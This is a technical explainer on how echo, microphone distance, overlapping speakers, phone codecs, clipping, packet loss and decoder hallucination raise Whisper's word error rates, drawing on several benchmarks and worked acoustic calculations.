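Suppose the room adds a single reflection, half as strong as the direct sound and two samples late, so that h = [1, 0, 0.5]. The speech is a loud sound followed by a quiet one, x = [8, 6, 1, 1]. Then

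- y[0] = 8
- y[1] = 6
- y[2] = 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5
- y[3] = 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4
- y[4] = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- y[5] = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The loud samples have not changed, but the quiet ones have risen from 1 and 1 to 5 and 4, and most of what they now contain is left over from the loud sound. The recording also continues for two samples after the speaker has stopped.

Audio samples can be positive or negative, so reflections sometimes cancel the speech instead of adding to it. Reflections can also arrive many samples after the direct sound. At Whisper's 16,000 samples per second, one that travels 3.4 metres further arrives about 160 samples, or a hundredth of a second, later. A room that takes half a second to go quiet has an impulse response of about 8,000 samples.

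Speaking louder helps against noise but not against echo, because doubling the amplitude of the voice also doubles the amplitude of its echo.

### Three measures of echo

RT60 is the time sound takes to decay by 60 dB, to a millionth of its original power. Background noise usually hides the end of this decay, so acousticians measure part of it and extrapolate. Goswami (2026) does this for *RIR-Mega-Speech*, a collection of echoing speech for testing recognisers, by fitting a straight line to the decay between 5 dB and 35 dB below the starting level and extending it to 60 dB.

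The direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR) compares the energy that arrives straight from the speaker with the energy that arrives by reflection:

DRR = 10 log₁₀(Σ h² over the direct sound / Σ h² over everything else)

In the example above, the DRR is 10 log₁₀(1² / 0.5²), or about 6 dB. The value depends on how much of the early sound counts as direct. Goswami counts only a 2.5-millisecond window centred on the first arrival, while some researchers include reflections up to 50 milliseconds later, which gives the same room a higher DRR.

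The clarity index, C50, compares the energy in the first 50 milliseconds with everything after it:

C50 = 10 log₁₀(Σ h² up to 50 ms / Σ h² after 50 ms)

A reflection that arrives 10 milliseconds late therefore lowers DRR, as Goswami defines it, but raises C50. Early reflections count as useful because they mostly overlap the speech sound that produced them and reinforce it, while later ones overlap the sounds that follow.

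It isn't clear which room measure best predicts Whisper's errors. Welch (2025), in *Evaluation of deep-learning speech recognizer in reverberation*, compared Whisper's WER with several. In measured rooms, reverberation time was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.998, compared with −0.78 for C50 at the left ear of a two-ear recording. In synthetic rooms, C50 was better, with a correlation of −0.99, compared with 0.75 for reverberation time. The best predictor evidently depends on how the rooms in a test differ.

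### Blurred consonants and distance

RT60 measures how long a sound's echo takes to die away. In a room with an RT60 of 0.6 seconds, sound decays by 100 dB per second. Suppose the echo of a vowel starts as loud as the vowel, and the next consonant is 20 dB weaker. The echo takes 0.2 seconds to fall to the consonant's level, and by then the consonant is usually over. With an RT60 of 0.3 seconds, it takes 0.1 seconds.

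In the spectrogram, this lingering energy fills cells that should show the consonant or a short silence. It masks speech much as noise does, but it also has the pitch and tone of a voice, so it can look like an extra speech sound.

Goswami listened to eight of the recordings that Whisper transcribed worst and found that it had written "zit" for "sit" and "bad" for "bat", and had left out short words such as "the", "a" and "to". These mistakes fit the explanation, because the echo of an earlier vowel can supply the hum that turns an "s" into a "z", and echo fills in the moment of silence that forms part of a "t" at the end of a word. However, eight recordings picked for being the worst can't show how common such errors are.

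Echo gets worse as the speaker moves away from the microphone, even though the room's RT60 stays the same. Each doubling of the distance weakens the direct sound by 6 dB. The reflected sound has bounced so many times that it is about equally loud throughout the room, so DRR also falls by about 6 dB.

Acousticians use a rule of thumb for the distance at which direct and reflected sound are equally strong, which is the point where DRR is 0 dB:

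d ≈ 0.057 √(V / RT60)

Here d is in metres and V is the room's volume in cubic metres. The rule assumes a source that sends sound equally in all directions. For an 80 m³ office with an RT60 of 0.5 seconds, d is about 0.7 metres. A headset microphone 3 centimetres from the mouth would have a DRR of about 28 dB, while a microphone 3 metres away in the same office would have about −12 dB. If the person talking faces the microphone, it would have a slightly higher DRR because the voice is louder in front of the mouth.

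### Simulated echo on audiobook speech

Goswami built RIR-Mega-Speech by convolving about 5,200 LibriSpeech recordings with about 5,000 simulated impulse responses for offices, classrooms, auditoriums and other indoor spaces. The dataset contains 117.5 hours of speech and lists RT60, DRR and C50 for every file. Goswami then ran Whisper small on 1,500 recordings, each once in its original form and once with the echo of one randomly chosen room.

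WER rose from 5.20% to 7.70%, an increase of 2.50 percentage points, or 48%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 2.06 to 2.98 points. Each recording is compared with itself, so differences in sentence difficulty can't explain the result.

The increase in percentage points is probably more reliable than the 48% relative increase. Whisper small's WER on the clean recordings was well above the 3.3% that Radford and colleagues reported on LibriSpeech's clean test set. Goswami removed only capitalisation and punctuation before counting errors, while OpenAI's normaliser also reconciles spellings and number formats, which may explain some of the difference. Formatting mismatches tend to appear in both versions of a recording, so they barely affect the increase in points, but they raise the clean rate and so make the relative increase smaller. With a clean rate of 3.3%, the same 2.5-point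 rise would be a 76% increase.

WER rose steadily with reverberation time, from about 6% at an RT60 of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to about 10% at 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. WER fell as DRR rose, and was close to its level on clean speech when DRR was above 10 dB. DRR had the strongest effect below 0 dB, where the reflected sound is stronger than the direct sound.

The worst results came from rooms that combined a long decay with a weak direct sound. The 25 worst recordings all had a WER above 50%, and most had an RT60 above 0.8 seconds and a DRR below −5 dB. The average increase of 2.5 points therefore combines many recordings that echo hardly affected with a few in which it caused very high error rates.

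Most of the simulated rooms have mild echo. Across the whole collection, the median RT60 is 0.36 seconds and the median DRR is 6.6 dB, which is closer to speaking into a nearby laptop than calling across a kitchen. The effect of echo also depends on model size. In *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026), echo added 15.5 points to tiny's WER but only 2.3 to large-v3's.

### Noise and echo together

Goswami also tested 500 of the echoing recordings with white noise. Once the recordings were set to the same loudness, Whisper small's WER rose from 8.00% without noise to 30.95% with noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 to 15 dB, which means the noise had at most a tenth of the speech's power.

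This experiment can't show whether noise and echo make each other worse or whether their effects simply add up. Testing that takes four error rates:

I = W(both) − W(noise) − W(echo) + W(clean)

If I is zero, the effects of noise and echo add up, and if it is positive, they compound. Goswami does not report W(noise), the WER for noise without echo. If the clean WER for these 500 recordings was about 5.2%, as in the larger test, W(noise) would have to be about 28% for I to be zero.

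That seems high. At 10 dB, noise added only about one point to the WER of the large-v3 model that Pranida and colleagues had retrained for Sundanese. Echo and noise may compound each other, but this comparison is weak evidence because Whisper small is a much smaller model and the noise was of a different kind.

Noise and echo could compound in a simple way. Researchers who add noise to echoing speech usually count the echo as part of the speech when they set the SNR. At a DRR of 0 dB, half of that speech power is echo, so the ratio of direct voice to noise is 3 dB lower than the SNR. At a DRR of −6 dB, it is 7 dB lower. The same SNR therefore means a harder recording in an echoing room than in a dry one.

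Chemudupati, Tahaei and colleagues (2023) tested all four conditions in *On the Transferability of Whisper-based Representations*, but not for transcription. They kept Whisper base's parameters fixed and trained small classifiers on its output to spot keywords, identify the request in a spoken command and recognise the speaker's emotion. They then added noise at −5 to 20 dB, simulated echo, or both. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the drops in percentage points.

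| Task | Clean | Noise | Echo | Both | Sum of the separate drops | Actual drop with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 97.63 | 96.98 | 89.58 | 88.18 | 8.70 | 9.45 |
| Commands | 95.17 | 88.74 | 85.05 | 80.88 | 16.55 | 14.29 |
| Emotion | 64.96 | 64.15 | 45.15 | 38.19 | 20.62 | 26.77 |

Noise and echo together did clearly more damage than the sum of their separate effects in the emotion task, roughly the sum in the keyword task, and less than the sum in the command task. The combined effect varied by task even with one model and the same kinds of noise and echo. Echo did more damage than noise in all three tasks, but noise caused most of the errors in Goswami's test, perhaps partly because the echo in its rooms was milder.

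Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) tested the combination on current recognisers in a larger benchmark, *FFASR*. They recorded 15 people reading English sentences in a chamber without echo, then simulated how the recordings would sound in 14 furnished rooms with background noise, at an average of about 4 metres from the microphone. The 15 leading recognisers had an average WER of 4.4% on the original speech. In the simulated rooms, it was 10.1% at SNRs of 14 dB or more, 20.5% at 8 to 12 dB and 41.3% at −2 to 6 dB.

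The two smallest Whisper models did far worse. At the lowest SNRs, WER reached 117% for base and 137% for tiny, because the models filled noisy or quiet stretches with repeated phrases and invented sentences. Saini and colleagues count the echo as speech when they measure SNR, and every simulated room has both noise and echo, so these results don't separate the effects of noise and echo either.

### From headset to distant microphone

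The AMI corpus contains about 100 hours of recorded meetings, each with three to five participants. Everyone wore a headset microphone while an array of eight microphones recorded the same conversation from a distance. Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on the headset recordings and on a single distant microphone. The table gives their WERs in per cent for greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most probable token at each step.

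| Model | Headset | Distant microphone | Rise in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 27.6 | 58.1 | 30.5 | 2.11 |
| base | 22.0 | 49.9 | 27.9 | 2.27 |
| small | 19.0 | 39.6 | 20.6 | 2.08 |
| medium | 16.6 | 36.0 | 19.4 | 2.17 |
| large-v2 | 16.9 | 36.4 | 19.5 | 2.15 |

The distant microphone slightly more than doubled the error rate at every model size, with ratios near 2.1 for tiny, small and large-v2. Tiny with a headset made fewer errors than large-v2 with the distant microphone, although large-v2 has 40 times as many parameters. In a meeting room, better microphones may reduce errors more than a larger model would.

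A more thorough search for the best transcript, in which Whisper tracked several candidates and retried suspect ones, raised the WER on the distant microphone from 36.4% to 39.9% for large-v2 and from 39.6% to 43.5% for small. On LibriSpeech, the same method slightly lowered the WER of both models.

The participants spoke the same words into both kinds of microphone, so vocabulary and speaking style can't explain the gap. But the recordings differ in more than echo. Moving the microphone from 3 centimetres to 3 metres away weakens the direct voice by 40 dB, while a projector fan stays about as loud. People also turn their heads and move around. In Saini and colleagues' simulated rooms, a moving speaker raised the average WER by 1.3 to 2.7 points at similar SNRs.

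Overlapping voices may matter more. A distant microphone picks up everyone at similar levels, whereas a headset picks up mainly its wearer. The standard AMI test cuts the recording into single utterances and compares each transcript with the words of one speaker, so if Whisper correctly transcribes what a colleague said at the same time, those words count as insertion errors.

According to *DiCoW* (2025), people talk over each other in 17.4% of AMI's test audio. The overlaps are widely spread. In *Large-Scale Pre-Training of End-to-End Multi-Talker ASR for Meeting Transcription*, Kanda, Ye and colleagues (2021) grouped utterances linked by overlap, and by their counts, 62% of the test set's words are in groups with more than one speaker.

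Kanda and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of overlap from that of distance, using their own recognisers. WER was 12.2% on individual headset recordings. It rose to 14.9% when they mixed the headset recordings together, which makes the voices overlap but keeps the microphones close, and to 21.2% with a single distant microphone. Overlap therefore added 2.7 points and distance 6.3, though the 2.7 includes the effect of no longer telling the recogniser where each utterance began and ended.

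With better equipment, overlapping speech can add more errors than distance does. In *VarArray Meets t-SOT*, Kanda, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported error rates of 9.9% for headsets, 13.4% for mixed headset signals and 15.5% for an array of eight distant microphones. Overlap therefore added 3.5 points in that system, and distance added 2.1.

Overlapping speech probably raises Whisper's error rate more than it raised that of either of these systems, which were specially trained to transcribe several people at once. Before its final training on real meetings, the 2021 model treated nearly every group of utterances as one person speaking, and its WER on the distant microphone ranged from 22.8% for groups with one speaker to 77.4% for groups with four. After that training, the range was 14.7% to 35.5%. Groups with more speakers may be harder to transcribe for other reasons too, but the size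 of the improvement suggests that many of the earlier errors came from the model's inability to handle several voices.

Several microphones help because software can combine their signals to pick out one speaker. *Listening to Multi-talker Conversations* (2024) describes a method that does this when given information about who is speaking at each moment. On AMI, the method closed 65.9% of the gap in WER between a single distant microphone and headsets. The benefit was larger where more speech overlapped.

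Whisper can also do much better with a single distant microphone. *DiCoW* adapts turbo to follow one chosen speaker by fine-tuning it on meetings and giving it information about who is speaking when. Its WER on AMI's distant microphone was about 17%, close to what the released large-v2 scores with headsets. The scoring method was different, and fine-tuning also taught the model AMI's vocabulary and transcription style, so the improvement isn't all due to better handling of overlap. Still, most of the words must have been recoverable from the distant recording, even though the released models' WER on it was more than a third.

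### One person across the room

Tests with one speaker give a better idea of the effect of distance because no voices overlap. For *BERSting at the Screams* (2025), Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues asked 98 actors to record themselves at home on their phones. The actors spoke, shouted and screamed nonsense phrases such as "fluffy baseboard yogurt division" with the phone at different distances.

| Phone position | medium.en WER (%) | turbo WER (%) |
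|---|---|---|
| Near the body | 24.9 | 22.4 |
| 1–2 metres away | 27.0 | 26.8 |
| Other side of the room | 35.0 | 32.1 |
| Outside the room | 45.1 | 45.3 |

Moving the phone to the other side of the room added about ten points to the error rate for both models, even with nobody else speaking. The true effect of distance may be larger, because some recordings near the body were made with the phone in a pocket or bag, or with a hand over the microphone, which raised the baseline error rate. Tuttösí and colleagues also removed clips with no audible speech, most of which were presumably recorded at the greatest distances.

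The overall error rates are high for other reasons. The phrases are nonsense, so the decoder can't use context to identify an unclear word, and shouting alone added about 15 points.

An older experiment shows a similar effect for ordinary sentences. The *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus* (2018) contains read speech played through loudspeakers in real rooms. A recogniser from the research institute SRI had a WER of 9.3% on the original recordings and 19.0% at distant microphones. With background sounds playing as well, its WER was between 27.6% and 33.0%. Distance roughly doubled the errors, as in AMI. This ratio is more informative than the difference in percentage points, because SRI's system predates Whisper and was much less accurate on clean speech.

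### Why meetings lose so many more points

Simulated echo raises the error rate by 2.5 points, while real meetings raise it by about twenty, and unrealistic simulation is an obvious possible reason for the gap. Many simulators treat sound as rays that bounce off surfaces, which ignores how low-pitched sound bends around furniture. Götz, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *Room-acoustic simulations as an alternative to measurements for audio-algorithm evaluation*, found that ray-based simulators matched measured rooms less well than one that models sound as waves. However, their tests covered programs that remove echo or estimate a speaker's distance, not speech recognisers.

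For speech recognition, a good simulation seems to produce error rates close to those from a real room. Saini and colleagues compared real impulse responses from one office with simulated versions, and the leading recognisers averaged a WER of 29.0% with the real responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones. The difference reached 12.7 points for some less robust systems. Both studies come from teams at Treble Technologies, which makes the wave-based simulator, so an independent test in more rooms would be more convincing. Even so, a gap of one or two points is far too small to explain the difference between Goswami's result and AMI.

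The starting error rate explains much more. Large-v2 gets 2.7% WER on LibriSpeech's clean test set but 16.9% on AMI's headset recordings, where people hesitate, interrupt themselves and leave sentences unfinished. If distance doubled the errors in both cases, WER would rise by 2.7 percentage points for the audiobooks and 16.9 for the meetings. Words blurred by echo are probably also harder for the decoder to guess from context in casual speech.

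The relative increases in Whisper small's error rate still differ, at 48% in Goswami's test and 108% in AMI. Goswami's rooms mostly had mild echo, and the main test had no added noise or second speaker, while the AMI microphone picked up weaker voices, room noise and other people talking. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes to Whisper's errors in AMI. Kanda and colleagues tested their own system on the headset recordings mixed together. Doing the same with the released Whisper models would at least separate the effect of overlapping speech from that of distance.

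## Telephone codecs, clipping and interrupted audio

Equipment and software can also damage speech between the microphone and Whisper. Telephone coding raises large-v3's error rate on read speech by about one percentage point at most, but a microphone with its gain set too high can double the rate. Bursts of noise between stretches of speech have little effect on most recordings of people reading aloud, but they can ruin the transcript of a casual conversation.

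### What a telephone line does to speech

Traditional phone networks sample sound 8,000 times per second, half Whisper's rate, and pass only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 Hz. Software can convert a call to 16,000 samples per second by adding samples between the existing ones, but this doesn't restore the missing frequencies. Much of the hiss that separates "s" from "f" lies above 3,400 Hz, which is one reason people clarify letters on the phone with phrases like "S for sugar".

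Telephone audio limited to 300–3,400 Hz lacks more than half of the frequency range Whisper can receive, but fewer than half of large-v3's 128 mel bands are lost because the mel scale compresses high frequencies. About 35 bands lie above 3,400 Hz and another 12 or so below 300 Hz. *Itgan at NADI 2026 shared task* (2026), which adapts Whisper to Arabic dialects, describes a collection with almost nothing above 2,100 Hz, which leaves 43% of the bands empty. WER in that collection varied by 39 points between eight countries with no clear link to bandwidth, and dialect seemed to matter far more.

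A codec is a method of compressing sound for transmission and rebuilding it at the other end. G.711 dates from 1972, and Ramalho et al. (2015), in *RFC 7655 G.711.0 Payload Format*, credit its long success partly to its ubiquity. It stores each sample as one of 256 levels, which lie close together near silence and further apart for loud sounds. The version for North America and Japan, called μ-law, approximates the curve

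F(x) = sgn(x) ln(1 + 255|x|) / ln 256

where x is the sample as a fraction of the maximum amplitude and sgn(x) is its sign. Of the 128 levels on each side of zero, about 29 cover amplitudes below 1% of the maximum, where even spacing would provide only one. Except near silence, the rounding error is at most about 3% of the sample, which is like adding noise more than 30 dB below the speech.

The spacing of the quantization levels matters. In *Factors affecting ASR performance*, Basu, Pavan K J and colleagues (2026) tested a Hindi fine-tune of Whisper large-v3 on audio with evenly spaced levels. Accuracy held up at 10 to 12 bits per sample but fell sharply at 8 bits, which G.711 also uses, but with unevenly spaced levels.

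The original codec for GSM mobile phones sends about a fifth as much data as G.711. For every 20 milliseconds of audio, it sends a formula that predicts each sample from earlier ones, plus a coarse description of the formula's errors. The receiving phone uses both to approximate the voice.

It isn't settled whether narrow bandwidth or coding raises error rates more. In Basu and colleagues' tests, the GSM codec consistently raised WER, while removing frequencies above 3,400 Hz without a codec left WER close to that of the original audio. Opus, a newer codec, had only a marginal effect. Yet Basu and colleagues conclude that bandwidth is the most critical audio factor, which is hard to reconcile with the small effect of the 3,400 Hz cutoff.

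*Where Words Begin and End* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for programs that mark when each word starts and stops. Reducing the audio to 8,000 samples per second raised one program's average timing error from 19.1 to 25.3 milliseconds, and GSM coding raised it only to 25.8. Both results could be right, because marking exactly where a word starts or stops may require high-pitched detail that isn't needed to identify the word.

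Simulated phone lines can also be cleaner than real ones. In *The Voice on the Line* (2026), calls reached a working voice agent with a steady layer of noise above the speech band. This noise disrupted programs for isolating the caller's voice, whose training had included narrow-band audio but never with energy above the band. On six noisy calls, filtering out everything above 3,800 Hz raised the number of words that a recogniser other than Whisper got right from 120 to 170 with one of these programs and from 165 to 180 with a second. Whisper's transcripts improved too. Six calls are a small sample, but a developer could easily try the same filter.

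### Clipping and noise gaps

Clipping happens when a signal is louder than the equipment can record. If g is the gain and c the largest value the equipment can store, each sample x becomes

y = max(−c, min(c, gx))

and the tops of the waves come out flat. Turning the volume down afterwards makes the flat tops smaller but doesn't restore their shape.

The flattening also creates new frequencies. A pure 500 Hz tone that clips severely approaches a square wave, which also has energy at 1,500 Hz, 2,500 Hz, 3,500 Hz and so on. The 1,500 Hz component has a third of the amplitude of the 500 Hz component. In speech, loud vowels clip first and add false energy to the upper rows of the spectrogram, while quiet consonants may not clip.

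A noise gap is a burst of noise between stretches of speech, such as the sound of a lorry passing while the speaker pauses. It doesn't cover any words, so a perfect recogniser would skip it.

### Testing each distortion separately

Boson AI's *WildASR* (March 2026) is a benchmark that applies these distortions one at a time, at several calibrated strengths, to English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean speech. The recordings come from FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud, and from MagicData's recordings of spontaneous conversation. Boson AI ran the distorted audio through seven systems: Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, Deepgram's Nova 2 and ElevenLabs' Scribe V1. Other parts of the benchmark cover accents, age groups, very short utterances and mixed languages.

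All the source recordings are of real people. Boson AI also compared real child speech with synthetic versions of the same sentences, and large-v3's WER was 21.7% on the real speech and 3.7% on the synthetic versions. This gap is a reason to be cautious about noise tests that use computer-generated voices.

The English results below are WERs in per cent, averaged over all seven systems.

| Condition | Read speech | Conversation |
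|---|---|---|
| No added distortion | 4.1 | 19.9 |
| Reverberation | 9.5 | 31.9 |
| Far-field | 15.8 | 26.0 |
| Clipping | 15.6 | 30.6 |
| Noise gaps | 6.7 | 87.6 |

These averages are a poor guide to Whisper's error rates because Nova 2 raised them. On read English, Nova 2 had a WER of 71.0% in the far-field condition and 60.4% with clipping, while the other six systems averaged 6.6% and 8.2%.

Large-v3's results on read speech are much better than the seven-system averages. The table gives WER for English and character error rate (CER) for the other languages, in per cent.

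| Condition | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added distortion | 4.2 | 7.5 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| G.711 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| GSM | 4.9 | 8.7 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Noise gaps | 5.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Far-field | 6.3 | 10.8 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Reverberation | 6.8 | 13.1 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Clipping | 8.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 9.0 |

Clipping reduced large-v3's accuracy the most in every language except Japanese, where echo and noise gaps both reduced it more. Other systems had different weaknesses. In English, Scribe V1 had the lowest WER with clipping, at 5.6%, but the highest with noise gaps, at 11.3%. A system that transcribes one kind of bad audio well may therefore do poorly on another.

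### Why G.711 looked worse than GSM

In WildASR's tests on read English, the seven systems had an average WER of 10.4% with G.711 but only 5.2% with GSM, even though GSM discards far more of the signal.

Qwen2-Audio accounts for the whole reversal. Its WER rose from 5.8% on the original recordings to 48.3% with G.711, but only to 8.8% with GSM. The other six systems all did slightly better with G.711 than with GSM, averaging about 4.2% and 4.7% respectively.

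Bandwidth can't explain Qwen2-Audio's result, because GSM also works at 8,000 samples per second. The test run may have been faulty, or transcription may have failed completely on some recordings. In one of Boson AI's examples from the phone tests, a long sentence about Tibetan meditation came out mostly as the label "[sigh]", repeated several times. Qwen2-Audio's result is no reason to think that G.711 is harder than GSM for Whisper.

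### Languages and speaking styles

The effect of noise gaps on one kind of speech is a poor guide to their effect on another. They raised the average WER by 2.6 points on read English but by 67.7 points on English conversation. In conversation, they raised CER by 10.3 points in Chinese, 118.9 in Japanese and 121.0 in Korean. The noise covers no words, and error rates can't rise by more than 100 points without many insertions, so the systems must have output a great deal of text that nobody said.

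One or two systems may account for much of this, as Nova 2 did for clipping, so 87.6% shouldn't be taken as Whisper's own error rate in conversation. Besides speaking style, the two sets of recordings differ in features such as vocabulary and sound quality. Conversation also wasn't always affected more. The far-field condition added 11.7 points to the error rate for read English and 6.1 to the rate for conversation, though Nova 2's failure inflates the first figure.

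Noise in the pauses did far less harm in Kovalev and Manocha's test, perhaps because their recognisers didn't use Whisper's decoder.

Independent annotators who transcribed samples from WildASR had an average error rate of 4.7%, so the speech was still mostly intelligible to people. Because this is a single average, it doesn't show how well they coped with clipping or noise gaps in particular.

Differences between languages are even larger on real phone calls than in the codec tests. *mu-bench* (Li and Ray, 2026) tested speech recognition services from six commercial providers, but not Whisper, on 4,270 utterances from 250 calls to an AI banking agent. A language model judged whether each transcript contained an error that mattered, such as a changed meaning or a misspelt name. The share of transcripts with such an error was 2.8% to 5.8% in English and 31.2% to 52.7% in Mandarin.

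The phone line probably isn't the main reason for that gap. About half of the Mandarin utterances contained details such as names, codes or email addresses, compared with 29% of the English ones. Across all the languages, utterances with such details had a lower WER than the rest (15.0% against 18.7%), but their transcripts more often contained a serious error (28.6% against 17.0%). A codec test on ordinary sentences may therefore be a poor guide to whether a bank's phone system will take down an account number correctly.

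### The worst tenth of recordings

An average WER can also hide the recordings that fail completely. The 90th percentile (P90) is the error rate that the worst tenth of recordings reach or exceed. Suppose that 95 of 100 equally long recordings have a WER of 2% and five have a WER of 60%. The average is 4.9% and P90 is 2%. If heavier distortion raises the WER of ten more recordings to 60%, the average rises to 10.7%, but P90 rises to 60%.

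Boson AI found a similar pattern when it gradually increased the echo on read English and Chinese speech. The overall error rate rose slowly, while P90 rose faster and the results for individual recordings varied more. This test used Qwen2-Audio, so it doesn't show at what point the same would happen with Whisper. But Goswami's results for Whisper small in echoing rooms were similarly uneven.

Boson AI proposes using the "elbow", the level of distortion at which P90 starts to climb more steeply, as a safety limit. Beyond that level, a voice agent might ask the caller to repeat the request instead of acting on the transcript. This is more useful than a limit based on the average, but P90 can miss failures that affect fewer than one recording in ten, as it did with the first five in the example above. A system that carries out bank transfers would need to check higher percentiles.

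### When pieces of the speech are missing

Internet calls travel in small packets, some of which arrive too late or not at all. In *Enhanced ASR Robustness to Packet Loss with a Front-End Adaptation Network*, Dissen, Yonash and colleagues (2024) simulated this by replacing random stretches of speech with zeros. The table gives the WERs, in per cent, of two Whisper models on German read speech.

| Share of audio lost | base | large-v2 |
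|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.2 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 20.8 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 39.0 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 60.7 | 8.3 |
| 40% | 102.2 | 13.4 |
| 50% | 141.2 | 26.4 |
| 60% | 140.4 | 51.8 |

Large-v2 transcribed speech more accurately with 30% of it missing than base did with none missing. The results in French, Russian and Spanish were similar. At 5% loss, large-v2's WER rose by at most 0.3 points in any of the four languages, while base's rose by 2.4 to 4.4 points.

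Ordinary calls probably lose much less audio than the higher loss rates in the table would remove. The "realistic" setting in *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, has an average loss of 2%, and each drop removes 150 milliseconds of audio. A 2% loss should barely affect large-v2's average WER, but one drop is long enough to remove a short word such as "not".

Repairing the gaps can help if the repair is designed for the recogniser. Dissen and colleagues trained a small network to fill in missing parts of the spectrogram so that Whisper made fewer errors. With half the German speech missing, it cut large-v2's WER from 26.4% to 10.3%. An existing program that repairs the sound itself was less reliable. On recordings from a public packet-loss competition, it lowered the base model's WER from 24.0% to 20.4% but raised large-v2's from 15.4% to 16.2%.

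Basu and colleagues used neural networks to recreate frequencies missing from low-bandwidth audio. The result sounded better to people but raised WER, as noise reduction often does. Simple resampling was less likely to raise WER.

An application can also delete speech by mistake before it reaches Whisper. Many applications use a voice activity detector, a small model that classifies audio as speech or silence, and discard whatever it labels as silence. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested this on 16 messages that one person dictated in a whisper. Large-v3's WER was 10.1% on the full audio and 51.4% after a detector removed the supposed silence. A developer who looked only at the transcripts could easily mistake the detector's errors for Whisper's.

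## Text invented when speech is masked or absent

Whisper often writes fluent sentences when a recording contains no speech or when noise covers the words. Researchers call this hallucination. Hallucinated text corresponds to nothing in the audio, unlike an ordinary mishearing such as "zit" for "sit". OpenAI's software has several checks meant to catch such text, but they miss much of it. Removing non-speech audio before transcription works much better, but it can also remove quiet or masked speech.

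### Why the decoder writes words nobody said

Bayes' rule helps to explain what the decoder does when the audio carries little information. It splits the probability of a transcript y, given the audio X, into two parts:

P(y | X) ∝ P(X | y) P(y)

P(X | y) is how well the audio X fits the transcript y, and P(y) is how likely the transcript is before considering the audio. Whisper doesn't calculate these separately, but a model trained on transcripts should roughly learn their product. If the audio is only the hum of a fan, no sentence fits much better than another, so the output depends mostly on P(y). Whisper often writes "thanks for watching", and *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) gives the many video transcripts in Whisper's training data as a reason.

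An empty transcript should still be the best match for a hum with no speech. But Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on only some of the audio windows without speech, so the model may have had too few examples where an empty transcript was correct.

Recognisers without this kind of decoder seem less prone to the problem. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Anas Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper large-v3 and a Conformer on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short clips of city sounds. Large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of the clips, and the Conformer for 13.52%. The Conformer uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which scores each moment of audio without using the words already written, so one invented word can't lead to the next. The two models also had different training data, so the decoder may not explain the whole gap.

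In a recording that also contains speech, invented words mostly count as insertions, so they can push error rates above 100%. This happened with noise gaps in Boson AI's tests on Japanese and Korean conversation. If Whisper transcribes a caller's ten words correctly and then writes "thank you for watching" eight times while a lorry passes, the 32 inserted words bring the WER to 320%.

A few such recordings can account for much of an average error rate. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, measured a WER of 60.7% on Malaysian speech for a version of turbo fine-tuned on Malay. Excluding the roughly 1% of clips in which a token repeated at least six times in a row lowered the WER to 33.9%.

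Hallucinations that replace masked or misheard words may add no insertions. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone says "ripped ocean jumper" and large-v3 outputs "Thank you." That makes two substitutions and a deletion, so WER is 100%, the same as for three misheard words. WER is undefined for a clip with no speech, because the reference contains no words to divide by. Researchers instead report the share of such clips for which the model outputs text.

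### Whisper's own checks

For each window of a long recording, Whisper first estimates the probability of its no-speech token. It then writes a transcript at temperature 0, which means without random choices, and the software tests the result in two ways. The first test uses the average log-probability of the n tokens in the transcript:

L = (1/n) Σ ln P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X)

A transcript fails the first test if L, the average log probability of its tokens, is below −1, which means that the typical token had a probability below about 37%. The second test divides the length of the text by its length after gzip compression, which shortens repeated passages. The transcript fails if this ratio is above 2.4, which suggests that the decoder is stuck in a loop.

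After a failure, a procedure called temperature fallback retries decoding at temperatures of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, stopping when a transcript passes both tests. At temperature T, the decoder picks a token with probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. If one token has a probability of 90% and the only alternative has 10%, the decoder picks the less likely token one time in ten at T = 1 but only about once in 59,000 at T = 0.2. Higher temperatures therefore add randomness, which can break a loop.

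The software discards the window as silent if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and L is below −1. Radford and colleagues required both conditions because the no-speech token alone wasn't reliable enough. Otherwise, the software keeps the text and, if the temperature was below 0.5, gives it to the decoder as context for the next window.

A stock phrase can easily pass the log-probability test. Suppose Whisper writes "thank you for watching" over noise, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95 for the four words. Only the first word was a guess, since the others follow naturally from it. The average log-probability, L, is about −0.35, well above the threshold, so the software keeps the text however high the no-speech probability is. Real speech under heavy noise could instead produce a low L and a high no-speech probability, and the software would then delete it.

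The compression test detects only repetition. An invented sentence that doesn't repeat itself compresses about as well as a real one, and a phrase as short as "thank you" gets longer when compressed with gzip.

Fallback can replace a loop with different invented text. The GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR model parameters non determinism temperature increment on fallback* quotes Whisper's creators, who acknowledge that the last attempts are less likely to loop but also less likely to be correct. These attempts are also random, so the same file can produce different text on each run.

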